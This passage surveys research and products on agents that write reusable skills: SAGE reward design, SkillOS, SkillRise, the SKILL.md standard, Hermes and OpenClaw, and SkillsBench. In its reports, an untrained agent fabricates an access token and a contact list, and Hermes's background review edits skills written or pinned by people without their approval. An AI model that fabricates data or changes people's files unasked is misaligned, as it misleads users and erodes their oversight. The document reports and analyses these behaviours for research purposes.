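Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026, *D-Skill*) got much larger gains from written instructions. They recorded a strong "teacher" model and a cheap "student" model attempting the same 99 spreadsheet tasks. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each pair of recordings without access to the correct answers, noted where the student had acted differently, and condensed the lessons into one document for the student to read. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the teacher and GPT-5.6 Luna as the student, Luna's score on 200 new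 tasks rose from 25.3% to 69.7%. Terra, which the researchers had given a ready-made skill to widen the gap between the two models, scored 78.5%.

Luna with the document costs 0.35 cents per task, 8.3 times less than the teacher, so each task saves about 2.6 cents. These savings cover the $3.28 cost of the analysis after about 130 tasks, or roughly 250 if the recorded runs are also counted. LATM breaks even after only a handful of questions, but each of its tools solves one type of puzzle, while the document covers spreadsheet work in general.

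In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) conclude that model-written tools help reliably only if the model using them is clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. They varied both the writer and the user of tools for operating websites. On a Reddit-style forum, the small GPT-5-nano completed 17.5% of tasks without tools, and 24.6%, 27.2% and 29.8% with tools written by GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. GPT-5 completed 47.4% without tools, 37.7% with GPT-4o's, 39.5% with GPT-5-mini's and 48.2% with its own.

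The model that uses a skill can also be too weak for it. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models written skills that had worked for strong ones. In six of eight settings, the weaker models did worse than with no skill. The skills left out steps that a strong model takes without being told, such as inspecting a file before editing it. When Lan and colleagues had a strong model compare the strong and weak models' runs and write out the missing steps, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on spreadsheet tasks rose from 25.5% to 48.5%. LATM's worked examples similarly show GPT-3.5 exactly how to call the function.

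A model sometimes does better with a library written by a weaker model. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did better on five of six measures with a library written by the weaker Claude Sonnet than with its own. Sonnet had made basic mistakes that Opus rarely made, so it wrote down more basic rules.

### Who plans for later use

In LATM, GPT-4 does nothing more after it wraps the tool. It gets no feedback on how often the cheap model calls the tool and no reward for later use. The researchers encouraged reuse by asking for a generic function, choosing tasks that would recur, and designing a dispatcher that collects questions until a tool is worth making. The operator, who pays for GPT-4's calls now to get cheaper answers later, has to calculate the break-even point.

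*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests models that have to judge for themselves whether a tool is worth making. A model sees 60 problems of eight types in sequence and may write only three scripts. It scores a point for every problem that a script solves, including later problems of the same type. Three types make up about 85% of the problems, so the best strategy is to skip each type the first time and write a script when it comes up again. Wang and Xu also gave the models the same choice as a game about collecting coloured balls.

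In the ball game, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI used only 4% to 28% of their choices on a type they had just seen for the first time. When they had to write working scripts, the figure was 88% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about waiting for more evidence in the game, but on the first script problem it just said it would write a script. Wang and Xu then taught a smaller open-weight model to wait in the ball game, but its choices about scripts did not improve.

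These models can weigh later use, as they did in the game, but they mostly don't when the choice involves writing code. An agent that fills a library with scripts may therefore be writing them out of habit, without planning for their later use. To make the writer consider later use, a designer would have to change its training, for example by rewarding it when a skill helps on the next task.

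## SAGE: training an agent to write skills for its next task

Two web-browsing systems from April 2025 relied on prompts alone to make an agent write skills for later use. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which starts once an agent has finished a task and a language model has judged it a success. A model turns the recorded clicks and keystrokes into Python functions such as `search_product`. It also rewrites the recording to call these functions, and the harness cuts every ordinary action after the last call. Without the cut, the replay would send the user the correct answer even if the functions did nothing. The agent then has to finish the task from that point. ASI keeps the functions if the task succeeds again, the run uses at least one of them, and every such call changes the web page. The functions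 passed in 15.6% of rounds. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 32.7% of tasks without skills, 36.3% with written workflows and 40.4% with ASI. Most of the gain seems to come from the check. On the shopping site, the agent completed 32.6% of tasks with unchecked workflows, 39.0% with ASI's checked functions rewritten as text, and 40.1% with the checked functions in callable form.

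In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), the agent practises before any user gives it a task. On a new website, GPT-4o proposes short tasks that the library does not yet cover, attempts them, and writes a function from each attempt that a model judges successful. The harness then runs the function, with invented inputs if the function needs any, and GPT-4o fixes the errors. After 160 rounds of practice per site, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. GPT-4o-mini, using the functions that GPT-4o had written, went from 9.2% to 14.1%. The agents still overlooked useful functions or gave them bad inputs. For example, one agent looking for cookies without nuts searched a recipe site for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing.

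Neither system changes the model's weights, so an agent writes skills only as well as its prompt and general training allow. It also gets no reward when a function it wrote proves useful later. SAGE, short for Skill Augmented GRPO for self-Evolution, adds a reward for functions that prove useful on the next task.

### A chain of two tasks

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes from a team at Amazon's cloud division, a different team from the one behind ASI. They trained their agent on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, including Spotify, the payment app Venmo and a phone, which an agent operates by writing Python. AppWorld has 250 scenarios of three tasks each, and the tasks in a scenario have similar instructions. In one scenario, the first task is to text any of the user's parents and siblings who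 don't have a Venmo account and ask them to join. The second is to do the same for siblings and roommates.

In each round of training, the harness draws two tasks from the same scenario. The agent starts the first with an empty library. It defines functions and calls each one straight away, and the harness saves every function that runs without an error. The agent then starts the second task in a fresh context, with a prompt that includes the saved functions but nothing else from the first task.

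This admission check is much weaker than ASI's, since a function can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. The prompt instructs the agent to write general functions, such as `spotify_get_songs_by_genre` rather than `get_pop_songs`, with parameters in place of fixed values such as an email address. It also forbids functions that call other stored functions, so a SAGE library can't build up in layers as Voyager's was meant to.

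After training, the agent solved the first Venmo task in about fourteen turns and wrote five functions: to log in to the phone, log in to Venmo, find contacts by relationship, check who had an account, and send the messages. It completed the second task by calling these five functions in order. The untrained model failed both tasks. On the first, it could not log in to the phone app, so it made up an access token and eventually a list of contacts.

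### A reward that depends on what happens next

A hand-written program checks the final state of the apps after each task and gives a completion rate between 0 and 1. Call these rates r₁ and r₂ for the two tasks. Let s₁ be 1 if the agent fully solved the first task (r₁ = 1) and 0 otherwise, and define s₂ in the same way. Let u be 1 if the agent used a function from the first task during the second. The rewards are

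R₁ = r₁ + s₁ · s₂ · u

R₂ = r₂ + s₂ · u

The agent also receives a penalty of 1 if it ends a task without writing any code. The table lists the possible cases and shows a failed task as 0, but failed tasks can earn partial credit, so the zeros may be anything below 1.

| First task | Second task | Function reused | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Solved | Solved | No | 1 | 1 |
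| Solved | Failed | Either | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | Solved | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Failed | Solved | No | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows differ only in what the agent did during the second task, yet R₁, the reward for the first task, is twice as large in one as in the other. In the fourth row, a function from a failed first task helped with the second, but the agent gets no reward for writing it.

These rewards change the model through *GRPO*, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The agent attempts the same pair of tasks eight times. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and the behaviour in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose all eight attempts solve both tasks, but the agent reuses a function in only four of them. Ordinary training gives every first task a reward of 1,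 so the model learns nothing from them. SAGE gives four of the first tasks a reward of 2 and the other four a reward of 1. The average is 1.5, so training pushes the model towards the first four and equally strongly away from the rest. All eight attempts did the first task equally well, and their rewards differ only because of what happened after that task had ended and the harness had cleared the context.

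In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivised episode covers both tasks. But the formula gives the agent the first-task bonus only if it solves the first task, so SAGE never rewards it for failing one task to do better on the next. Extra steps don't lower the reward as long as the agent stays within the turn limit. An agent therefore gives up almost nothing by writing a more general function than it needs, and we can't tell from the experiment whether it would do so if it had to give up something significant.

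### Results on AppWorld

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. It followed the skill-library prompt too poorly to learn from reinforcement directly, so they first trained it to imitate 1,129 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then trained it with SAGE on 24 scenarios. For comparison, they trained the same base model with plain GRPO, one task at a time and without a library.

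The table gives results on 168 test tasks, averaged over three evaluations. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent solves all three of its tasks. An agent with a library carries functions over from one task to the next.

| | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no library | 39.2 | 18.6 | not reported | not reported |
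| Untrained, with library | 30.7 | 19.6 | 13.4 | 2,988 |
| Plain GRPO, no library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation of Claude, with library | 55.2 | 41.7 | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| SAGE, with library | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 1,475 |

SAGE beats plain GRPO by 8.9 points on scenarios but by only 2.8 on single tasks, which is about as much as scores vary between evaluations. The task gap is wider on a harder set of 417 tasks, some of which involve two apps not seen in training. On that set, SAGE completed 50.1% of tasks and 32.4% of scenarios, while plain GRPO completed 40.7% and 26.9%.

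The untrained model did worse at single tasks once it had to work with a library. Part of the drop came from the new prompt, which asks the model to define functions before using them. The stored functions also contributed, since the model did better, completing 34.7% of tasks, when Wang and colleagues kept the prompt but left the library empty. However, it finished more whole scenarios with the functions (19.6%) than without them (14.9%).

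They ran the same test on the agent trained with SAGE:

| SAGE agent | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its library | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| With an empty library | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 | 1,937 |

The stored functions made almost no difference to the share of tasks completed. Of 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, the agent solved about 121 with its library and 120 without it. However, it completed all three tasks in 34 scenarios with the library, compared with 31 without it. A function that works for one task in a scenario will probably work for the other two, and a faulty function can spoil all three, so reuse mostly changed which tasks succeeded by grouping successes in the same scenarios. The library's clearest benefit in these results was saving about four steps per task.

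The saving in tokens is weaker evidence that the library helps. The abstract reports that SAGE uses 59% fewer tokens than plain GRPO. But when Wang and colleagues first trained the plain GRPO agent to imitate Claude, as they had with SAGE, it used 1,284 tokens per task, fewer than SAGE. The model seems to have learned to write briefly from Claude's runs. Imitating Claude didn't help plain GRPO on scenarios, where it scored 51.2%, so it can't explain SAGE's lead there.

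### Three reward designs

Wang and colleagues trained two more versions on the same two-task chains to see whether the bonus for reuse mattered. The *outcome-based* reward drops both bonuses, so R₁ = r₁ and R₂ = r₂. The *chain-based* reward adds 1 to each task's reward if the agent solves both, whether or not it reuses anything.

| Reward | R₁ | R₂ | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Steps per task |
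|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | r₁ + s₁ · s₂ · u | r₂ + s₂ · u | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |
| Outcome-based | r₁ | r₂ | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
| Chain-based | r₁ + s₁ · s₂ | r₂ + s₁ · s₂ | 67.9 | 56.6 | 15.7 |

Under the outcome-based reward, the agent's work on the first task earns no reward for helping with the second. The agent can still learn to use the functions it finds during the second task, since they help it there. The chain-based reward does link the two tasks, but it brought no clear improvement, and the agent trained on it used its skills the least. Wang and colleagues suspect that early in training the agent often solves both tasks without reusing any skills, and that the bonus then reinforces this behavior.

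Rewarding the first task for success on the second is therefore not enough, and tying the bonus to reuse seems to matter. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from SAGE's first-task bonus, because SAGE also differs from the outcome-based version in its R₂ bonus, an ordinary reward for using a tool within the current task. Wang and colleagues did not train a version with only the R₁ bonus, which would have separated the two effects.

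### How far the result carries

Agents trained on chains of three tasks completed 54.8% of scenarios, compared with 60.7% for shorter chains. The paper attributes this to the agent writing most of the useful functions during the first task, so that later tasks mainly reward it for using them. The eight attempts also build increasingly different libraries as the chain gets longer, which makes comparing their rewards less informative. Longer chains also take more compute.

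The setting also suits reuse unusually well. Tasks in the same AppWorld scenario are close variations on one request, some with identical wording and a different user. In the main evaluation, the harness was given each task's scenario and showed the agent only that scenario's functions. When the harness instead picked the five functions whose descriptions best matched the task, much as Voyager does, the agent completed 56.0% of scenarios, hardly more than with an empty library. Matching the new task's wording to that of earlier tasks brought the figure back to 60.1%, but this works in AppWorld because the wording repeats.

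Every AppWorld task also comes with a hand-written checking program, which most real work lacks. Li lists the quality of the check among the factors that repeatedly affect how well reinforcement learning with skills works. All the results come from one benchmark and one base model. That model needed a stronger model's runs to reach its best score, and completed only 25.6% of scenarios when trained with SAGE from scratch. Newer models write functions far better without special training, so SAGE might add less to them, or it might work without a stronger model's runs.

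### Training the skill writer separately

Several groups took up the idea in 2026. Most split the work between a solver with fixed weights and a second model that writes and maintains the skills. The second model never solves tasks itself, so its reward has to come from how well the solver performs with its skills.

In some designs this reward comes from an immediate trial. *SkillMentor* (2026) looks for tasks that the solver fails, writes candidate skills for them, and rewards the writer based on whether each candidate improves the solver's behaviour. A skill enters the library only if it produces a large improvement, and the harness deletes it if its success rate later falls below 5%.

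Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, test each new skill on one other task. A small model with 4 billion parameters reads recordings of a coding agent at work and writes skills from them. For each skill, the harness looks up a task that seems to fit and has the coding agent attempt it with the skill in its prompt. The reward is

R = λQ + A · E

where E is the score on that task minus the agent's average score without the skill, Q is a language model's rating of the skill's quality, and λ sets the weight of that rating. A, between 0 and 1, is a model's judgement of how closely the agent followed the skill. Suppose the agent normally solves the task in a quarter of its attempts and now succeeds, so E is 0.75. If it only half followed the skill, the skill gets credit for 0.375. Without A, a skill that the agent ignored would collect the full 0.75.

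The writer's reward depends on one task, chosen from a fixed pool because it matches the skill, so it is a favourable proxy for the skill's value in future work. Still, the average pass rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 29.3% to 40.4% on software tasks and from 25.9% to 36.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, which was not used in training. The skills also raised the average pass rate of GPT-5.4-mini, a coding agent the writer had never worked with, from 21.8% to 31.6%. Li and colleagues built the library by running the agent on the test tasks beforehand, but withheld from each task any skill that came from it. Training also taught the writer to merge and drop skills, which cut the library from 1,252 skills to 676, and the pass rate rose slightly.

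### Rewards that cover several later tasks

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillOS* that rewards over short chains mostly teach a model to add skills, because the harm from a stale or conflicting skill comes too late to affect the reward. They train a *curator*, a model that can insert, update and delete skills, on groups of related tasks. Its reward gives equal weight to the solver's average success on the tasks after the first in each group and the share of the curator's edits that are valid. It also includes smaller bonuses for a compact library and a good rating from another model.

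On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a Qwen3-8B solver completed 47.9% of tasks without skills, 53.1% with an untrained curator of the same size and 61.2% with the trained one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, as an untrained curator, the solver completed only 50.7%. Training on related tasks also mattered, since the trained curator's figure fell to 57.3% when the training groups contained random tasks. Nearly all of the curator's edits were insertions early in training, but the share of updates grew over time, while deletions stayed rare. *EASE* (2026) uses the same average over later tasks but trains the curator with a pool of different solvers, so that it learns to fit skills to each solver's behavior.

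An average over the group blurs the question of which edit helped. SkillOS gives every edit in a group the same reward, even the one after the last task, which no task ever uses. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, assign credit more precisely, and they return to a single model that does both jobs. The model solves a task, rewrites a single document of skills, and takes only that document into the next task. Its reward for solving a task is that task's result. Its reward for rewriting the document after task i contains nothing from task i and is a discounted sum of what follows:

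G(i) = γ · r(i+1) + γ² · r(i+2) + …

With chains of three tasks and γ = 0.6, the rewrite after the first task earns 0.6 r₂ + 0.36 r₃, and the rewrite after the second earns 0.6 r₃. There is no rewrite after the third. In SAGE, by contrast, the agent solves the task and writes the skill in the same code, so both share a single reward.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 85.9% of ALFWorld tasks, against 83.6% for the best method without skill writing and 79.7% for plain GRPO. The gains were larger in a simulated online shop (84.4% against 77.3%) and on simulated science experiments (54.6% against 46.1%). Varying γ between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the training results by only about one point. At 0.3, the third task has a weight of just 0.09 in the reward for the first rewrite, so the model seems to learn most of what it needs from the next task.

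Lu and colleagues also tested the model on longer chains than it was trained on. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 83.6% in chains of two tasks and 87.5% in chains of six, while the comparison methods showed no steady improvement. The gain is five of the 128 test tasks, so it is suggestive at best. If the gain is real, the model keeps writing documents that help over five later tasks, although its training credited each rewrite for at most two.

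How long a skill can keep receiving these rewards is a design choice. Unlike libraries in real use, which keep their contents, those in SAGE, SkillOS, EASE and SkillRise start each training chain empty, so a skill can't receive any reward after its chain ends, even if it would have been useful later.

*UniSkill* (2026) comes closer to real use because its library persists during training. The paper follows one skill over time, which at first listed the cabinets, dining table and fridge as places for an agent in ALFWorld to look for an object. The agent succeeded in six of eight attempts and needed 28 interactions on average. The system then added the shelves, microwave and stove burners to the list. When the same task came up again later in training, the agent retrieved the updated skill, succeeded in all eight attempts and needed 17 interactions on average. But the agent's weights had also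 changed in the meantime, so the skill may account for only part of the improvement.

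## Packaged agent skills and who writes them

The libraries in SAGE and its successors belong to particular training programs. Most people who use agents instead encounter skills as folders of text files that a model can read and follow without further training. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced this format in October 2025.

### A folder with a SKILL.md file

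Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. The file opens with a header that must include a name and a description. The name can have at most 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary text in any form. The folder may also contain scripts, longer reference documents, and materials such as templates.

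Take again the sales office whose agent merges the files of twelve branches. One month, the Lyon branch's total comes out about a hundred times too high. After several failed attempts, the agent finds that the branch's new accounting software writes 1234,50 where the old one wrote 1234.50, and that the merging script drops the comma. It fixes the script and saves this file in a folder called `merge-branch-sales`:

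```
---
name: merge-branch-sales
description: Merges the branches' monthly sales files into one table.
  Use for the monthly branch report, or when a branch total looks
  about 100 times too high.
---
1. Run scripts/merge.py on the folder of branch files.
2. Compare each branch's total with the last line of its own file.
3. If a total is 100 times too high, the branch writes decimals with
   a comma. Run the script again with --comma and the branch's name.
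4. If any dates fall outside the month, read references/dates.md.
```

In the scheme S = (C, π, T, R), the description is C, the condition for using the skill, and the instructions are π. The format has no field for T, the point at which to stop, so the author must put that in the instructions or leave it to the model. It also has no field for evidence that the procedure works. The standard's validation tool checks only the header and the naming rules, so a skill whose instructions have never worked can pass. Authors may add their names to the header, but the header does not show whether a person or an agent wrote the text.

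### Loading in stages

Agents load skills in stages, which Anthropic calls *progressive disclosure*, because reading every skill in full at the start of each session would leave little room for the task. At startup, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. If a description fits the task, the model reads that skill's SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them.

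Next month, the sales agent starts with two short entries from its skill's header. When somebody asks for the report, it reads the four steps and runs the script without reading its code. It doesn't open `dates.md` if the dates are in order. Similarly, Anthropic's example skill for PDF files keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file. A script in the same folder lists a form's fields, so neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the model's context.

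At these sizes, the descriptions of 200 skills take up about 20,000 tokens, while their full instructions could take up a million. A session that uses two of the skills needs at most 30,000 tokens for all the descriptions and the two sets of instructions. The length of the reference files hardly matters, since most sessions never open them.

The list of descriptions still grows with the library. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, limits it to roughly 2% of the model's context window, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. In a window of 200,000 tokens, that leaves room for about 40 entries of 100 tokens each. If the list exceeds the limit, Codex first shortens the descriptions and then leaves some skills off the list, with a warning. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every listed skill takes up context on every turn, whether or not the model uses it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*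 therefore recommends a command that reports how much context each skill takes up and how often Claude uses it.

In Voyager, the harness picked which functions the model saw, but with packaged skills the model chooses from the list. A skill with a vague description, such as the specification's bad example "Helps with PDFs", may go unused even if its instructions are excellent.

### From a company format to a shared standard

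Anthropic first supported skills only in its own products. On 18 December 2025 it published the format as an open standard, so that people could move skills between products from different companies. Codex and Nous Research's Hermes Agent both follow it. Portability is limited because products add their own features. Claude Code, for example, lets a skill's header choose which model runs it. Support for the standard's experimental field for pre-approved tools also varies between products.

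On 22 October 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where a steering committee from several organisations directs it. Jones reports in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, that more than 70 agent platforms support the format. In seven months, people and companies listed a million skills on the registry skills.sh, and users installed them nearly 280 million times. An installation doesn't mean that an agent ever used the skill, and the count of skills leaves out those in private folders, where an agent would normally save its own.

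### People, and agents that people ask

Jones writes that "the expertise in a skill comes from people", and her examples support this. At the company Brainlabs, employees in all kinds of jobs submit skills through a shared workspace, and colleagues review them before agents receive them. Engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills for work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, and use them with agents from several companies.

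The person with the expertise often doesn't write the file, though. Codex includes a skill creator that asks what the skill should do, when an agent should use it, and whether it needs scripts. In an example from OpenAI's *Build skills*, a user asks for a skill that reads dice notation such as 3d6, rolls each die separately and reports the total. Hermes Agent's `/learn` command turns a web page, a book or the conversation so far into a skill. In both cases a person decides to create the skill and can read it immediately.

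Claude Code's optional skill-creator plugin adds a much stricter check. It runs test requests in fresh contexts with and without the skill, grades the results, and compares success, time and tokens. It can also compare two versions of a skill without showing the grader which is which. These tests roughly measure the difference a skill makes to a later run, which is what SAGE's successors reward, but the user has to ask for them and write the cases with the plugin's help.

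Claude Code's `/verify` command can create a skill as a side effect of a user's request. A user runs it to check that a change to a program works. If nobody has recorded how to build and start the program, Claude works it out and writes the steps that worked to a skill file in the project's folder. Later runs and other agents in the same project follow these steps, and colleagues get the file once someone adds it to the shared repository. Claude edits the file only if following it caused a problem, such as a failed command.

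The new file can also change what Claude does in later sessions without being asked. If a session starts with a project skill called `verify`, Claude Code's standard instructions tell Claude to run it before each commit (a recorded change to the code), except for changes to documentation or tests. Running the command once to check a single change may therefore lead Claude to make the same check before later commits.

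### Agents that save skills unasked

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, an assistant that people can reach through chat services, both save skills by default without being asked. The table draws on Nous Research's *Skills System* and *Curator* for Hermes, and on OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* and *Self-learning*.

| | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent saves a skill during its work | After a multi-step task worth repeating, a dead end it got past, or a correction from the user | After hard multi-step work that the user is likely to repeat |
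| When a background review looks for more | About every 10 turns | After 10 rounds of the model's loop in one conversation, once the system has been idle for 30 seconds |
| Whether a person approves the skill | Only if the user turns approval on | Only if the user turns on draft mode, which covers background reviews |
| Who gets the skill | Later sessions under the same user profile, and others if the user chooses a shared folder or publishes it | The same agent only |
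| What happens to an unused skill | Moves to an archive after 30 days, if a background review created it | Moves to an archive after 30 days |

OpenClaw's background review runs on a copy of the conversation with one added instruction. The model may make at most one change, and only for a kind of task that the user will ask for again. The change must be based on a correction from the user, a method found by trial and error, or a fault in an existing skill. The instruction rules out one-off tasks, temporary failures, guesses and personal facts. Most reviews are expected to change nothing.

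The reviewing model therefore has to predict which tasks will come back. Wang and Xu tested this kind of judgement in *AllocBench*, and models did poorly once the choice involved writing code. OpenClaw gives its model clearer instructions and the user's actual conversation, which may help. It also removes a skill from the active library if nobody uses it for 30 days, which corrects some wrong guesses. Unless the skill is harmful, a wrong guess then does little more than take up some space in the list of descriptions.

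The clean-up doesn't remove faulty skills that agents keep using. During a background review, OpenClaw blocks every tool except the one that edits skills, so the model can't try out the procedure it is writing down. Before saving a skill, OpenClaw checks its header and file sizes and scans its text for secrets such as passwords. Hermes runs a style check that gives warnings but never blocks a save. Unlike ASI's check, neither product's standard check repeats the task with the new skill, so the main evidence that a skill works is the single run that produced it.

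Hermes can save a skill on little evidence that the method works. In an outside test, CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the agent repaired a faulty script that trains a small prediction model. The script then reported an accuracy of 1.0, and Hermes saved the approach as a skill called `data-cleaning-for-machine-learning`. A perfect score may mean that the data were easy, or that answers leaked into the training data. Hermes's default settings don't require anyone to rule out a leak before later projects can use the skill.

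OpenClaw once made the good argument that people should review new skills because a bad skill can repeat a mistake in future work, whereas a user can ignore one bad answer. An earlier OpenClaw guide, *Skill workshop plugin*, describes the plugin as experimental and off by default, and earlier releases held new skills as proposals for the user to review. Skills now take effect immediately, and OpenClaw keeps the previous version so the user can undo the change.

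Requiring approval keeps a new skill from affecting any work until someone reads it. If a skill takes effect without approval and the user can only undo it later, a mistake in it affects every run that loads it until someone notices. The user may miss the mistake because OpenClaw reports background changes in its control panel and, by default, not in the chat service where the user may be talking to the agent. But OpenClaw holds at most 50 drafts per agent and stops saving new ones when the list is full, so if the user never reads them, the agent eventually stops learning from its reviews.

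Hermes goes further by also letting its background review edit skills that people wrote or downloaded. The review can edit even skills the user has pinned, because pinning only prevents deletion. A file written by a person can therefore gradually fill with the agent's text. A ledger saves the files before and after each change, so the user can reverse a single edit.

It is less certain that Codex writes skills without being asked. In *Memory Lifecycle Management*, a developer's account of the product, Vaughan (2026) lists a folder of SKILL.md files among the files Codex writes when it condenses earlier conversations into memories. OpenAI's *Memories* describes the stored files as summaries, lasting entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence, and does not mention skills. Memories are also off by default, so Codex mostly writes skills when users ask for them.

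People designed the harnesses of Hermes and OpenClaw, like Voyager's, to prompt the model to write skills for later runs. Hermes's system prompt includes a request to record workflows, and OpenClaw starts a review at the tenth round. The model then chooses what is worth keeping.

### How skills on GitHub change

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tracked changes to skills on GitHub. They began with 196,970 repositories that had at least a few stars and some activity between September 2025 and 23 April 2026. These contained 296,051 candidate skill files. The researchers kept files with more than three commits, dropped commits that only fixed typos or spacing, and removed duplicates. This left 84,200 skills from 7,776 repositories, with 750,898 commits.

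After their creation, 58.5% of these skills had fewer than five edits, and 4% had more than 20. The share with so few edits must be higher among skills in general, because the sample leaves out files that hardly changed, and more than a third of the skills collected had no substantive commit after the first. Edits come in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous one. Huang and colleagues think authors adjust a skill quickly after its first uses and then leave it alone. Of the skills with more than 20 edits, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or project files, which probably need updating whenever the project changes.

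The researchers classified the contents of 383 sampled skills by hand and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, label the rest. Nearly all skills contain a procedure, but only 14.6% include scripts and 35.2% include a step for checking the result. About half explain what to do if something fails. More than a quarter (28.9%) never state when an agent should use them, which is a serious gap because the model chooses skills by their descriptions.

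Huang and colleagues examined the edits to 5,628 skills that each had more than ten commits, in repositories with more than 40 stars. Of the changes, 50.4% improved a skill that already worked, most often by filling in something missing. Another 13.1% shortened or simplified a skill, and 2.4% reorganised one. People who write public skills therefore rarely merge and restructure them as libraries such as PSN do. Only 4.7% of changes affected steps for checking results, so edits mostly leave that gap in the original files unfilled.

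These percentages are approximate. The researchers based their categories of edits on 404 commits to only 27 skills, and the model's labels agreed with human ones about 82% of the time for the kind of edit and 84% for its purpose. People confirmed only 876 of the 1,156 commits that the model had labelled as security improvements. One security scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of these commits and more after 12.5%, while another found fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, but these results give little reason to assume that an edit meant to make a skill safer has done so.

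The study doesn't measure how many of the skills were written by agents. Huang and colleagues refer to "developers" throughout, but a commit records the account that submitted a change, and its owner may have asked an agent to write the text. The sample probably also misses most skills that agents save unasked, because Hermes and OpenClaw store these on the user's machine, and they reach GitHub only if someone publishes them. The sample could include files that Claude Code's `/verify` writes, since they are saved in a project folder that the researchers searched, but nothing distinguishes them from files that people wrote.

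A product's own records may not show who wrote a skill. Hermes marks some skills with `created_by: agent`, but Nous Research warns that the mark only controls whether automatic maintenance may archive a skill. Users can apply it to skills they wrote themselves, and Hermes leaves it off skills that the agent wrote during a conversation. The share of agent-written skills among those in use is therefore unknown. Benchmarks such as SkillsBench, which compare skills that agents write for themselves with curated ones, avoid this problem by recording who wrote each skill from the start.

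## Do skills that agents write for themselves help?

The simplest way to measure whether a skill helps is to run an agent on the same task with and without it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillsBench* for 87 tasks from eight fields, including office work, finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, and a script, rather than a language model, grades the result. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, giving each three attempts at every task with curated skills and three without.

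Contributors took the curated skills from public repositories or from their own professional experience. Li and colleagues rejected any skill that gave away a task's file names, expected results or exact solution. The task instructions don't mention the skills, so the agent has to choose them by their descriptions. In one task, the agent must identify US river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents made up simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts succeeded. With a curated skill that names the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and explains how to compute it, 68.5% of attempts succeeded.

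Across all tasks, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models already know most of the standard methods. These results are for good skills, which Li and colleagues picked from the top quarter by quality. Their average rating was 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The pass rate still fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill used a heavier or more fragile method than the agent would have chosen itself.

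### Writing a skill before trying the task

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write such skills themselves. They used three combinations and split each attempt into two sessions. In the first, an agent received the task and a single skill, Anthropic's skill-creator, and was told to write skills for that type of task without solving it. In the second, an agent with a fresh context attempted the task with only those skills.

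Writing and solving were not fully separated for Claude Code. The two sessions ran one after the other in the same container, so files other than the skills could carry over. For Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the agent wrote the skills once per task and every solving run reused them.

| Pass rate (%) | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
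| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

In SkillsBench, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 86 tasks and older models, they lowered it by only 1.3 points. The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the set-up, but self-written skills didn't help on average in either version.

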